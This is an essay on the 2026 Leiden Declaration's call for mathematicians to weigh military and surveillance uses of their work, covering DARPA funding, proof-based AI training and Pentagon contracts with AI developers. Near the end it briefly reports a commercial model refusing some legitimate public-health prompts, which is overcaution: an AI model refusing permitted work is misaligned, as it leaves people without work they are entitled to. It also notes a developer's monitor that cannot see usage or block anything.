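# The Leiden Declaration's call for mathematicians to weigh military and surveillance uses of their work

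## What the Leiden Declaration says about war and surveillance

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), by Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, is a public statement on how mathematicians should respond to artificial intelligence (AI). A working group of 16 researchers from 15 universities published it on 2 June 2026, and the International Mathematical Union (IMU), the worldwide federation of national mathematical bodies, endorsed it the same day. Most of its 11 pages concern how mathematicians should disclose their use of AI, credit earlier work and check proofs. In a smaller part on harm outside mathematics, the working group names warfare, oppression, mass surveillance and the undermining of democracy, and asks mathematicians to withdraw from harmful work if necessary.

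### Origin and structure

The idea for the declaration began in a bar in Cambridge, according to the Lorentz Center's *Interview with Jim Portegies*. Ursula Martin of Oxford, Michael Harris of Columbia and Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist of AI at Leiden University, realised there that they would all attend the same workshop and could use it to start a community document. The workshop, the Lorentz Center's *Mechanization and Mathematical Research*, ran in Leiden from 15 to 19 September 2025. About 60 people from ten countries came, including mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists. Sixteen participants then spent eight months writing the text, with comments from many colleagues. Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, convened the group.

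The group was slow to agree. Portegies recalls moments when their differences seemed too large for them to make any recommendations, and a purely descriptive document seemed safer. Harris, introducing the authors' press release in his newsletter (Silicon Reckoner's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* (2026)), writes that the group discussed the Declaration's possible scope at length and that its members' relations to AI were "extremely varied". Ochigame told Gizmodo, for *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*, that they published only once they had reached full consensus. All sixteen authors therefore accepted each sentence on war and surveillance. The need for consensus probably helps explain why those sentences are so short and general, since people who disagree can more easily accept a broad phrase than a precise one.

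The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* opens with a preamble, five values and five threats to those values. Its numbered edition then lists 23 recommendations: eleven for individual mathematicians, eight for mathematical organizations and not-for-profit funders, and four for policymakers. An unnumbered section on commercial AI follows. Passages on wider harm appear in every part except the recommendations to organizations and funders.

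### The duty to care and the risk of complicity

The five numbered values are internal to the discipline: the certainty and understanding that proof gives, the attribution of results to authors, open verification, evaluation by shared standards, and the expert judgment that mathematicians form in research they direct themselves. After this list, Alper and colleagues write that mathematicians are also "inhabitants of a shared world" and have "a duty to care for other people and our environment".

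This duty is the moral basis for everything the working group later writes about war. The group states it in half a sentence, offers no argument for it, and doesn't rank it against the numbered values, although they can conflict. For example, the declaration lists mathematicians' freedom to set the direction of their own research among the sources of the discipline's strength. If that freedom leads a mathematician to a problem with military uses, the list of values doesn't settle whether the freedom or the duty should prevail.

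Like the values, the five threats all concern mathematics itself: unreliable proofs, missing attribution, distorted incentives, premature publicity and lost autonomy. War and surveillance come up in a separate paragraph after the fifth threat, where the group observes that people are already discussing what large-scale investment in AI means for warfare, mass surveillance, political disruption and environmental damage. It calls these concerns grave and adds that by failing to act, "we run the risk of becoming complicit" in supporting technologies that threaten more than the practice of mathematics.

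To be complicit is to share responsibility for another's wrong by contributing to it. The Leiden Declaration does not explain how large or how close a mathematician's contribution must be to count. Its sentence on complicity warns of a risk, and the "we" in it includes the drafters. The sentence also places the fault in inaction, so a mathematician who has never dealt with an AI company could become complicit by doing nothing. The next line asks for "a considered response from the mathematical community" and introduces the recommendations as that response. On this reading, even a rule about disclosing software in a paper is part of avoiding complicity, which stretches the word a good deal.

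The June 2026 announcements of the declaration differed in how prominently they presented war and surveillance. The press release on Silicon Reckoner places concerns about warfare and mass surveillance "on top of" the five threats and mentions withdrawal from harmful work. Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration* (2026), an adapted version of the same release, omits both passages but keeps a general remark about considering tools and their ethical implications. In *IMU News 137*, the IMU's secretary general, Sorger (2026), also refers to the ethics of tools and collaborations without naming war or surveillance.

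### Advice on choosing tools

The tenth recommendation to individuals concerns the AI systems and other software that mathematicians use. Alper and colleagues note that some tools "and their developers" will align with the Declaration and others will not, and they ask mathematicians to consider this when deciding which tools to use, if any. They suggest checking whether a non-proprietary, energy-efficient or small-scale system would do. If none would, they ask mathematicians to consider whether keeping to the Declaration's values is worth a delay in getting results.

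The recommendation does not mention war or surveillance. They are relevant only indirectly, through its mention of developers, which makes a company's conduct, including any military contracts, a reason for or against using its product. But the drafters use the verb "consider" throughout and never "avoid", and they give no list of acceptable suppliers or test that a supplier must pass. A mathematician could think about a company's defence work, keep using its model and still have followed the recommendation.

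The Leiden Declaration recognises, under its third threat, that researchers can lose ground by refusing technologies from organizations whose values they reject. This would happen if hiring committees and funders came to reward AI-assisted results, and it would also affect colleagues who cannot get access to the technology. Students and early-career mathematicians are the most exposed, since in the declaration's view the threats in general often affect them most.

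### The ethics recommendation

The eleventh and last recommendation to individuals (hereafter "the ethics recommendation") is headed "Evaluate the ethical consequences of your work, and take action accordingly" and is three sentences long.

The Leiden Declaration credits mathematics with technology that has greatly improved everyday life for many people, but adds that mathematics "has applications in the development of technology" that serves warfare, oppression, mass surveillance and the undermining of democracy. It tells mathematicians to evaluate the ethical consequences of their research to the best of their abilities and, if necessary, to withdraw from harmful work. It also tells them to enter only into external partnerships "which respect the values articulated in this Declaration".

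The three sentences don't mention AI. They are about mathematics in general, so the recommendation applies to number theory that helps an agency break codes, or to the statistics behind a police watch list, even where no AI model is involved. It also extends beyond university research. In the preamble, the working group writes that much of the text applies equally to teaching, mentoring, funding and the "use of mathematics in the wider world". The recommendation therefore also addresses mathematicians who work for an arms manufacturer or an intelligence service.

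The opening sentence describes work that can serve both civilian and military or security purposes, which specialists in research ethics and export control call dual use. The Leiden Declaration does not use the term. It mentions both good and bad applications but does not say what to do when one theorem has both, which is the usual situation for a pure mathematician. The sentence also covers the development of technology from mathematics and the later use of that technology, but does not say how far a mathematician's responsibility extends.

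The Leiden Declaration does not define "harmful", "warfare" or "mass surveillance". Oppression and the undermining of democracy are wrong by definition, but warfare includes both invasion and defence against it, and many people believe that a state under attack may justly fight. Including warfare in the same list could mean that all work for armies is harmful, or that such work needs scrutiny before anyone takes part in it. A pacifist and a designer of air-defence systems could therefore both sign the sentence in good faith. Mass surveillance ordinarily means collecting or analysing information about whole populations rather than named suspects, but readers must decide for themselves where to draw the line between it and ordinary police work.

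The instruction has two qualifications. "To the best of your abilities" limits the duty to what a person can reasonably find out, but sets no standard for how hard to look. "If necessary" makes withdrawal conditional without specifying when it is necessary. Individual mathematicians decide alone how hard to look and when to withdraw. "Withdraw" could mean leaving a job, declining a grant, ending a collaboration or holding back a paper. The heading's broader phrase, "take action accordingly", could also cover milder steps such as raising an objection with an employer, but the text below it mentions only withdrawal and the choice of partners.

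The Declaration condemns no employer and names no company, army or security agency. Its ethics recommendation includes no procedure, so there is no committee for mathematicians in doubt to consult, no promise of help for those who withdraw, and no penalty for those who ignore the advice. The closest it comes to support is asking organizations to provide legal representation and to help develop codes of professional practice for mathematicians who collaborate with industry. It also asks funders to consider its values when they assess projects between academics and industrial partners. A funder could turn down a project on those grounds, which would be a kind of sanction. But both provisions concern industry, and neither covers research grants from a defence ministry.

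The sentence on external partnerships covers a military grant, and its opening "Only" makes it the most firmly worded sentence in the recommendation. Its effect depends on which values a partner must respect. Five of the Declaration's values concern proof, credit, openness, evaluation and expert judgment. A military sponsor that let its mathematicians publish freely and credited them properly might satisfy all five. It would then conflict only with the duty to care for other people, which is the least specific of the commitments. Classified work conflicts with the values more directly, because the third requires mathematical arguments to be transparent and open to independent verification. The Declaration gives a clearer reason to refuse secret research than to refuse research for weapons.

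The IMU endorsed the declaration but interpreted it less strictly, even on openness. Sorger thinks it is unrealistic to expect every useful partnership to meet academic standards in all respects, and would rather give mathematicians guidance on the tradeoffs.

Organisers of later discussions have treated the vagueness as a problem still to be worked on. The Fields Institute, a mathematical research centre in Toronto, announced a panel series called *Engaging with the Leiden Declaration* that would treat each recommendation as an open problem in practice. The announcement describes the recommendations as "written at the level of principle". The series ran in the autumn of 2026, and one session paired the ethics recommendation with the one on open science.

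### Regulation and the AI industry

The third of the Leiden Declaration's four recommendations to policymakers is to regulate the AI industry. Alper and colleagues' concerns include the industry's "involvement in military and mass surveillance programs", misinformation, and damage to democracy and the environment. They join others in asking for "significantly increased public oversight".

This is the only place where the working group explicitly mentions military programs. The group wants governments to oversee companies, but it does not ask them to ban military AI, limit what their own armed forces may buy, or stop any surveillance program. The customers for such programs are mostly governments, so the regulator would often also be the buyer. The group does not discuss this difficulty. Ochigame told Gizmodo that regulation is a priority because it affects so much more than mathematics.

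The Leiden Declaration's most specific factual claim about war is in its section on commercial AI. The Declaration argues that formal proofs attract AI developers because a computer can check them without human oversight, which gives developers an almost unlimited source of feedback for training. These proofs are written in a computer language so that a program can check every step. Some of the models that result are general-purpose, which means that a company sells them for many tasks and the same system can serve a student, a business or an army. The Declaration says that some of these general-purpose models "are being commercialized for applications that raise grave ethical concerns", and it repeats the four harms from its ethics recommendation.

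The claim covers only "some" models and concerns what companies sell them for, not what buyers have done with them. The Leiden Declaration cites no contract or product. It also attributes to developers, without adopting it, the assumption that skill in proving theorems carries over to reasoning in general. The argument depends largely on this assumption, because if the skill did not carry over, mathematical training data would contribute little to a model's usefulness to an army.

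Portegies has described the connection more cautiously in interviews. In *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration*, an article by his university's news site Cursor, he said that mathematicians' work can help improve models which may then serve warfare or mass surveillance. The Declaration makes the same point about training, but states it without "can" or "may". He told the Lorentz Center that it is unclear what happens to the data users feed into commercial systems, and that in the worst case a person's mathematics serves "mass surveillance or other military purposes you never signed up for".

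In Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, Ochigame objected that companies use the work of mathematicians who had no intention of contributing to AI and gave no consent. The ethics recommendation offers these mathematicians little, because they cannot withdraw their contribution once a theorem is in a published library. In its fourth recommendation to organizations, the working group holds that developers should not train on authors' material without consent, and that publishing agreements should let authors opt out. Its stated reason is authors' rights, but the opt-out would also serve a mathematician who objects to military use.

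The Leiden Declaration is sympathetic to mathematicians who chose to work with AI companies. It acknowledges that these companies offer well-paid jobs, computing resources and interesting problems at a time when universities are short of money and academic posts are insecure. It also accepts that many of these mathematicians did not expect their work to involve such large ethical questions.

The Declaration makes two demands on collaborations between mathematicians and industry. They should meet, at minimum, the standards it sets for mathematicians elsewhere. These include the ethics recommendation, so mathematicians inside a company should also evaluate the uses of their work and withdraw if necessary. The collaborations must also respect the "freedom of conscience" of the people who work for or contribute to them, which the Declaration describes as a freedom to talk openly about a company's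 policies and priorities. An employee who publicly criticised a military contract could appeal to this freedom, but one who refused to work on the contract could not, even though freedom of conscience is commonly understood to include the freedom to refuse. The Declaration concedes in the same section that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions, and so no means of enforcing either demand.

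### What signing commits a person to

The Leiden Declaration's *Terms of participation* define a signature as a public statement of support for the text on the website at the time of signing. Anyone aged 16 or over may sign, whatever their profession. Signatories tick three boxes to agree to the public display of their details, confirm that they have read the privacy notice, and accept the terms. They may add a comment of up to 2,000 characters and may withdraw their name at any time without giving a reason. The organisers promise not to change the text that people have already signed.

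The website's terms do not restrict a signatory's research. They are formally a contract under Swiss law, but they govern use of the website and prohibit impersonation, spam and advertising. A signatory could work on a targeting system without breaking them. The organisers do not ask signatories to report what they have evaluated or given up. A signature also does not bind an employer, since the terms state that an affiliation identifies the person and implies no endorsement by the institution. Organisations cannot sign. The organisers display their endorsements separately and, as the Leiden Declaration's *About this website* explains, leave them out of the count.

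More than 130 people had signed the Leiden Declaration by the time Gizmodo reported its launch on 2 June 2026. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) reports that the figure had passed 2,100 by 11 June. Harris calls all the signatories mathematicians, although anyone can sign. Growth then slowed, with 4,445 names on the website on 24 November and 4,487 on the declaration's *Signatories* page on 4 December.

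These totals measure support for the whole document, since people cannot sign for single recommendations. Someone who cares only about proper attribution counts the same as someone who signed because of drone strikes. The comments give some indication of why people signed, but few signatories leave one. Among the first hundred entries on the list of 4 December, five had a comment, and only Jennifer Duncan of the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid mentioned warfare.

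## How mathematical work ends up in military and surveillance AI

Mathematics can reach an army or a security service by at least four routes. Some mathematicians work for a defence or intelligence body. Others publish theory that engineers later apply to tracking or targeting. AI developers train general-purpose models on mathematics and sell them to many kinds of buyer, and they also use mathematical results to advertise those models. The Leiden Declaration mentions all four routes but traces none in detail, and the evidence for them varies considerably.

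### Working for a defence agency

Direct work usually starts with a call for proposals, in which an agency describes the research it wants. Mathematicians propose a project, and the agency signs a contract with their university and receives the results. Intelligence agencies also employ mathematicians to make and break codes, but publish little about that work.

A current example is Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath), a 36-month program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage technology for the US military. In its call for proposals, *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025), DARPA asks for an "AI collaborator" that would speed up progress in mathematics by orders of magnitude. Some teams build software that breaks a theorem into lemmas, the intermediate statements that together prove it, and translates between ordinary mathematical prose and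 a formal language that a computer can check. Other teams test the software. They might remove a lemma from a research paper and see whether the software can work out the missing statement, prove it formally and explain the proof in plain language. DARPA wants the software to succeed on 90% of test problems, at 100 times the speed of a graduate student working by hand.

None of these tasks is military. When applicants asked about uses outside mathematics, DARPA answered in its *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), "This program focuses on pure math." It won't consider uses such as software verification when it evaluates proposals. It expects the work to be unclassified, doesn't plan to restrict publication of fundamental research, and encourages teams to release their software as open source.

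DARPA states the military purpose in its justification. Under the heading "National Security Impact", it lists hard problems that the United States may not have decades to solve. The first is finding faster algorithms for factoring semiprimes, the products of two prime numbers. The widely used RSA encryption system is secure only because very large semiprimes take so long to factor, so anyone with a fast method could read messages that others believe to be private. The list also includes climate models, food security and safer AI. In a footnote, DARPA says mathematics arguably won the Second World War through the atomic bomb, jet propulsion and the breaking of the Enigma cipher. Its reviewers rank a proposal's contribution to DARPA's mission, including the "national security technology base", below scientific merit but above cost.

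DARPA chose 13 university-based teams on 21 March 2026, according to UCLA. UCLA's team has a $5 million contract and includes Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians. NYU researchers are automating the translation of papers into Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, because translating one page by hand can take an expert from a day to several weeks. The University of Maryland's *UMD to Lead DARPA-Funded Effort to Accelerate Mathematical Discovery With AI* describes a $2.6 million project at Maryland and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that aims to record experts' strategies and failed attempts and turn them into material for training AI. A team led from UC Irvine will hold four-day workshops for groups of about 20 mathematicians to see whether the tools help with unsolved problems.

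Harris notes that Tao has also endorsed the Leiden Declaration. The two positions are compatible, since the drafters do not ask mathematicians to refuse defence money, and expMath at least nominally meets the drafters' demand for openness. But if the teams release their software freely, any army or security agency can use it without a contract.

Mathematicians who take military funding can say they are doing basic research, with no particular use in mind. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) question whether that label separates research from war. They downloaded 46,175 calls for proposals from the US government's grants database, narrowed them to the 9,292 from the Department of Defense, and kept the 7,187 that were PDF files. The calls date from late 2007 to late 2023. The researchers searched them by keyword, grouped recurring programs by title, used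 a statistical model to sort passages by topic, and then chose documents to read closely.

Widder and colleagues found military aims in many funding calls for basic research. In the 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, the US Department of Defense asks for "blue sky" research without specific applications, then requires it to relate to "long-term national security needs". It also hopes to train students for the defence workforce. In another call, the Army Research Office suggests that work on lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could support artillery targeting. The favoured fields included mathematical ones. In one large program, control theory was prominent in the late 2000s, big data and network science replaced it around 2012, and AI later came to dominate. Widder and colleagues argue that the basic research label gives academics "moral wiggle room" by hiding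 their connection to the battlefield.

A call for proposals shows what a funder hopes to get, but not what the researchers then did. The study also relies on selected documents, which it describes as indicative, and does not trace whether the grants led to weapons. It does show that a sponsor can have a military purpose for work that a university classes as basic research. The expMath call fits this pattern closely.

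### From a theorem about graphs to a tracking camera

Mathematicians can also contribute to surveillance without any contact with a military sponsor. One example begins in 1931, when the Hungarian mathematician Dénes Kőnig proved a theorem about bipartite graphs, which are networks whose points fall into two groups, with links only between the groups. A matching is a set of links in which no two share a point. Kőnig showed that the largest matching has as many links as there are points in the smallest set that touches every link. Jenő Egerváry extended the result to weighted links the same year.

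In 1955 the American mathematician Harold Kuhn turned their ideas into a procedure for assigning people to jobs at the lowest total cost, and named it the Hungarian method. He published it in the *Naval Research Logistics Quarterly*, a journal of the US Navy's research office.

Software that follows people through a video has the same kind of assignment problem. Suppose it is following two people, A and B, and detects two figures in the next frame. Figure 1 is 1 metre from A's last position and 3 metres from B's. Figure 2 is 2 metres from A's and 6 metres from B's. If the software matches A with the nearest figure, B must have moved 6 metres, and the total movement is 7 metres. The other pairing gives a total of 5 metres and is more likely to be right. With two people, a program can try both pairings, but with 100 people the number of possible pairings has 158 digits. The Hungarian method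 finds the one with the least total movement in roughly a million steps.

Tracking software usually combines this method with a filter that Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960. The filter predicts where each person will be in the next frame from their estimated position and speed, then corrects the estimate when a new, imprecise measurement comes in. In 2016 Alex Bewley and colleagues put the two together in a simple tracker called SORT, which they tested on videos of pedestrians.

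Military demand for such software is well documented. In 2010 DARPA invited proposals for Mind's Eye, a "smart camera" for unmanned ground vehicles that would carry out surveillance during operations. Widder and colleagues write that the camera was meant to recognise actions such as a person leaving a building, and to infer that an object was still inside if someone carried it in and came out without it. To do this, software must keep track of which person is which, and matching is a standard way to do that. The account of the call mentions no tracking algorithm, so the link between Kőnig's theorem and this camera is inferred from the task.

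Biologists use the same mathematics to follow cells under a microscope, and taxi companies can use it to assign drivers to passengers. No one needed Kőnig's permission to build on his work, and he could not have foreseen video surveillance in 1931.

### Mathematics as training material

AI developers use mathematics in a different way. They need problems that a model can attempt and a computer can mark, and formal proofs are unusually well suited to this. Take the statement that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean it can be written like this:

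```
theorem sum_even (a b : Nat)
  (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
  ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n
```

The symbol ∃ means "there exists". The first line introduces whole numbers a and b, and the second assumes that each is twice some whole number, k or m. The last line is the claim to be proved, that a + b is also twice a whole number, n.

A model now has to supply n and show that it works. Suppose it first tries n = k × m. Lean rejects the proof because 2k + 2m does not generally equal 2(k × m). If k is 1 and m is 2, for example, the left side is 6 and the right side is 4. The model then tries n = k + m, and Lean accepts the proof because the equation follows from ordinary algebra. *Banach Lattices and Phase Retrieval* (de Dios Pont, Liehr and colleagues, 2026) explains that a small core program called the kernel checks every proof using only Lean's basic logical rules.

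In reinforcement learning the verdict becomes the reward. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) gives the usual definition, in which x is the statement and y is the attempted proof:

R(x, y) = 1 if y proves x, and 0 otherwise.

The training program samples several attempts at each statement and adjusts the model to make attempts like those that earned a 1 more likely. Some developers also use Lean's error messages. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to receive the checker's report during an attempt and correct its mistakes over several rounds.

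A computer can write new problems as well as mark them, so the supply is almost unlimited. Replacing 2 with 3 in the example gives a new theorem about multiples of 3, and the same works for every other whole number. A program can also write theorems about sums of three numbers, or about products. Marking doesn't require an answer key, because Lean needs only the statement and the attempted proof.

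Automatic marking makes a large difference even in small experiments. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that rewarded correct final answers instead of formal proofs. It used 200 training steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 answers per problem, for a total of more than 1.6 million marked answers. A person who spent one minute marking each answer would need over 13 years of full-time work.

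Easy variants soon stop being useful, because a model that proves all of them gets the same reward every time and learns nothing from the comparison. Developers therefore need harder and more varied statements, which is one reason they value mathematicians' papers and formal libraries. Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. If someone typed a + a instead of a + b in the last line above, Lean would certify a different and less interesting theorem.

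A model that only writes Lean proofs has little obvious military use. The Leiden Declaration raises concerns about general-purpose models, which developers also sell to the military and security customers discussed in the next section. Training these models on proofs makes them more useful to those customers only if the skill carries over to other work.

### Whether skill at proof carries over

According to Harris, the AI industry has spent extraordinary resources betting that mechanised theorem proving is key to "a more general capability for reasoning". Researchers have tested the related claim that training on mathematics problems improves other abilities.

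Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first examined more than 20 published models trained to reason. Most of those that did well in mathematics did not show similar gains in other areas. The researchers then ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained copies of it only on mathematics, one by reinforcement learning with a reward for each correct final answer, and the others by imitating worked solutions from a larger model.

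The copies were trained on the same subject, but the training method made a large difference. The copy trained by reinforcement learning improved on every reported test, including programming and science. The imitating copies improved at mathematics but lost other skills. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, one of them fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, while the copy trained by reinforcement learning rose slightly to 70.0%.

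Cheng and colleagues later trained the same Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan's collection and repeated the training on Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. The table gives scores in per cent before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

| Test | Huan and colleagues, Qwen | Cheng and colleagues, Qwen | Cheng and colleagues, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
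| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Advanced science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Detecting false content (HaluEval) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

Qwen's gains in programming and science held up but were smaller, and the gains on the last two tests turned into losses. On the table's non-mathematical tests, Gemma barely improved at programming and did worse on the rest. However, its score on another test, which involved answering questions in conversation, rose from 52.3% to 78.6%. On a test of using software tools, Qwen fell from 30.9% to 22.7%, while Gemma rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. Both models also scored lower on two safety tests after the training.

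The planning scores are somewhat suspect. The untrained Qwen model scored 10.7% in one study and 54.3% in the other, yet the trained versions were almost level. Untrained models often give answers in a form that a test cannot read, so much of the gain in the first study probably reflects formatting. This affects Huan and colleagues' main measure, the Transferability Index, which divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics and multiplies by 100. Anything above zero counts as transfer. They report 79.6 for other reasoning tasks, but with 54.3% as the starting score for planning, the index falls to about 14, which still counts as transfer.

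Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation for the mixed results. In their mathematical model, an AI system first selects a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning strengthens the strategies that worked in training and suppresses the rest. Let S be the strategies that training favours for a new problem, and M the strategies that actually work on it. In an idealised limit, the chance of choosing a working strategy after training is

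P(after) = P₀(S and M) / P₀(S),

where P₀ is the probability before training. Suppose that a model uses strategies A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and that training on mathematics favours A and B. If only B works on a new task, the chance of choosing it rises from 30% to 37.5%. If only C works, the chance falls from 20% to zero. The same training can thus help with one task and harm another.

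Their observations partly fit this picture. On 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies that Qwen used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. However, 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the untrained model. Sixteen attempts are too few to tell whether those strategies were new or had just been rare before.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from mathematics itself. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a smaller Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy got mathematics problems and a reward for correct answers. Another got ordinary chat requests and a reward from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. On HumanEval, a programming test, the mathematics-trained copy rose from 58.5% to 82.9% and the chat-trained copy to 82.3%. The chat-trained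 copy was nearly as good on a standard mathematics test and better on advanced science, where the mathematics-trained copy did not improve. The mathematics-trained copy did better on the hardest competition problems, scoring 14.3% against 11.7%.

Other work also found uneven transfer between subjects. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that training a small model in any of several subjects raised its mathematics score by about 20 percentage points, but that training in other subjects barely improved its skill at logic and puzzles. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) reports that the benefit to other subjects varies sharply with the subject of training. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) examined transfer from artificial reasoning tasks to mathematics. Its models carried over a general preference for structured reasoning, but still needed practice in mathematics to execute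 the steps well.

The experiments by Huan, Cheng and Yin rewarded correct final answers, while the Leiden Declaration describes an assumption about formal proof. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a closer test, which used a separate automatic checker for each theorem and rewarded a model for finding counterexamples. The model's score on a test of school-level word problems rose from 83% to 88%, while training by imitation alone gave no improvement. This result shows transfer from one kind of mathematics to another and is not evidence about planning or intelligence analysis.

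These results support a modest version of the assumption, which is that reinforcement learning on mathematics often improves programming and sometimes improves science or planning, depending on the model. They don't show that theorem proving produces general reasoning, or that mathematics is the only way to get these gains. The three main experiments used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and fairly short training runs. The leading companies train far larger models on mixtures of subjects and publish few details, so it remains unknown how much formal proofs contribute to a model that an army might buy.

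### What leading models still need from mathematicians

If models now prove major theorems themselves, companies may depend less on mathematicians' help than the Leiden Declaration suggests. Models have improved rapidly. De Dios Pont and colleagues describe getting one useful idea from a model in late 2024 and then nothing comparable until March 2026, when they discussed a difficult problem in signal recovery with GPT-5.4. The model proposed a strategy that the mathematicians recognized as sound, although it carried out most of it incorrectly. They corrected the errors, filled in the details with the model's help and had a proof checked in Lean within 72 hours. The mathematicians still chose the problems, supplied many of the ideas and decided which suggestions to pursue.

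They also wrote that most open research questions were beyond the models they had used. That was fair in the spring of 2026 but is out of date for the strongest systems, which have since proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. By mid-October, OpenAI's public collection of AI-produced mathematics held 719 manuscripts, after three withdrawals, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026).

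Much of what AI still depends on mathematicians for is their judgment and past work. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of science, have committed $15 million in money and resources to an effort that will pay mathematicians to evaluate AI-produced research. A checker can establish that a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem matters or who deserves credit for the ideas behind it. The Maryland expMath project seeks a record of how experts fail before they succeed, which published papers rarely contain.

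The models have also already learned from generations of published mathematics, and a new paper adds very little to that. Yin and colleagues found that most of the gains in mathematics and programming from their training were in place after only 1,000 prompts, although their model was small and had already learned from a huge amount of text. A mathematician who withheld new theorems from AI developers would probably have almost no effect on the next model's abilities. Expert reviewers who refused to work for developers would have a greater effect.

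### Mathematical results as advertising

A mathematical result can also help sell a model, even if the result did not improve it. A company announces that its system has solved a famous problem, the press repeats the announcement, and potential buyers conclude that the system reasons well in general. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* calls this kind of publicity misleading because it presents success on particular mathematical problems as a measure of a product's general reasoning ability. One of its recommendations to policymakers, headed "Don't believe the hype", advises governments to consult experts, including mathematicians, instead of relying on press releases.

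The experiments on transfer give some support to this objection. If training on mathematics can make a model worse at following instructions, then a prize-winning proof is poor evidence that the model will follow orders reliably or identify a target correctly. It would be better evidence that the model can do closely related work, such as programming or cryptography.

It is much less clear how far such publicity affects military buyers. The expMath kickoff in Arlington, Virginia, which more than 130 people attended, included something close to a sales presentation. DARPA's *expMath* page has videos of five companies, including Harmonic, Axiom and Math Inc., presenting their approaches to proving theorems with AI. DARPA states that the material implies no endorsement. The audience also included academics and AI researchers, so the event shows only that companies promote mathematical AI at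 meetings organised by a military agency.

Mathematicians can take part in this publicity in small ways, by suggesting a problem, checking a proof or giving a journalist a quotation. Independent reviewers can expose an exaggerated claim, but a favourable verdict from a respected mathematician is worth more to a company than its own press releases.

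## What AI companies supply to armies and security agencies

The Leiden Declaration is right that companies are selling general-purpose models for warfare. Four leading American developers, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed contracts with the US Department of Defense in 2025, and in June 2026 a Pentagon official told a court that the military uses a version of xAI's model for targeting. The declaration's claim about mass surveillance is harder to check. Several developers have accepted terms that could allow it, but governments publish little about how their security agencies use these models. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, where lawsuits have revealed contracts and internal emails.

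### Contracts and permitted uses

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists this as an undisputed fact in Anthropic's lawsuit against the defence department. Since March 2025 the military has had its own versions, called Claude Gov, which it accesses through other companies' platforms. In an April 2026 order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), three appeals judges wrote that the department had used Claude "in connection with various military operations".

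The Pentagon took on more suppliers in July 2025, when its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (*CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies*, 2025). The official announcements gave few details, but the news site The Intercept later obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers through a freedom of information lawsuit. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

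The papers give an idea of what the military wanted, though they are heavily redacted and a contract for a prototype doesn't show what soldiers later did with it. According to The Intercept (2026), the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a special version of its model with "minimal refusal rates". Commercial models refuse some requests that their developers consider dangerous, and this can obstruct legitimate government work. In 2025 the ordinary version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

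Anthropic sold Claude to the military under a usage policy that allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines select and attack targets without a human decision. But these limits existed only in the contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see directly how the military uses Claude and has no technical means of enforcing the policy. A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the program cannot block anything.

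On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced further agreements, this time to run AI on its classified networks. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) lists eight companies in a letter to the defence secretary: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some mainly supply chips or computing power, and Reflection had not yet released a model. The department told Congress little about the contracts except that they allow "lawful operational use".

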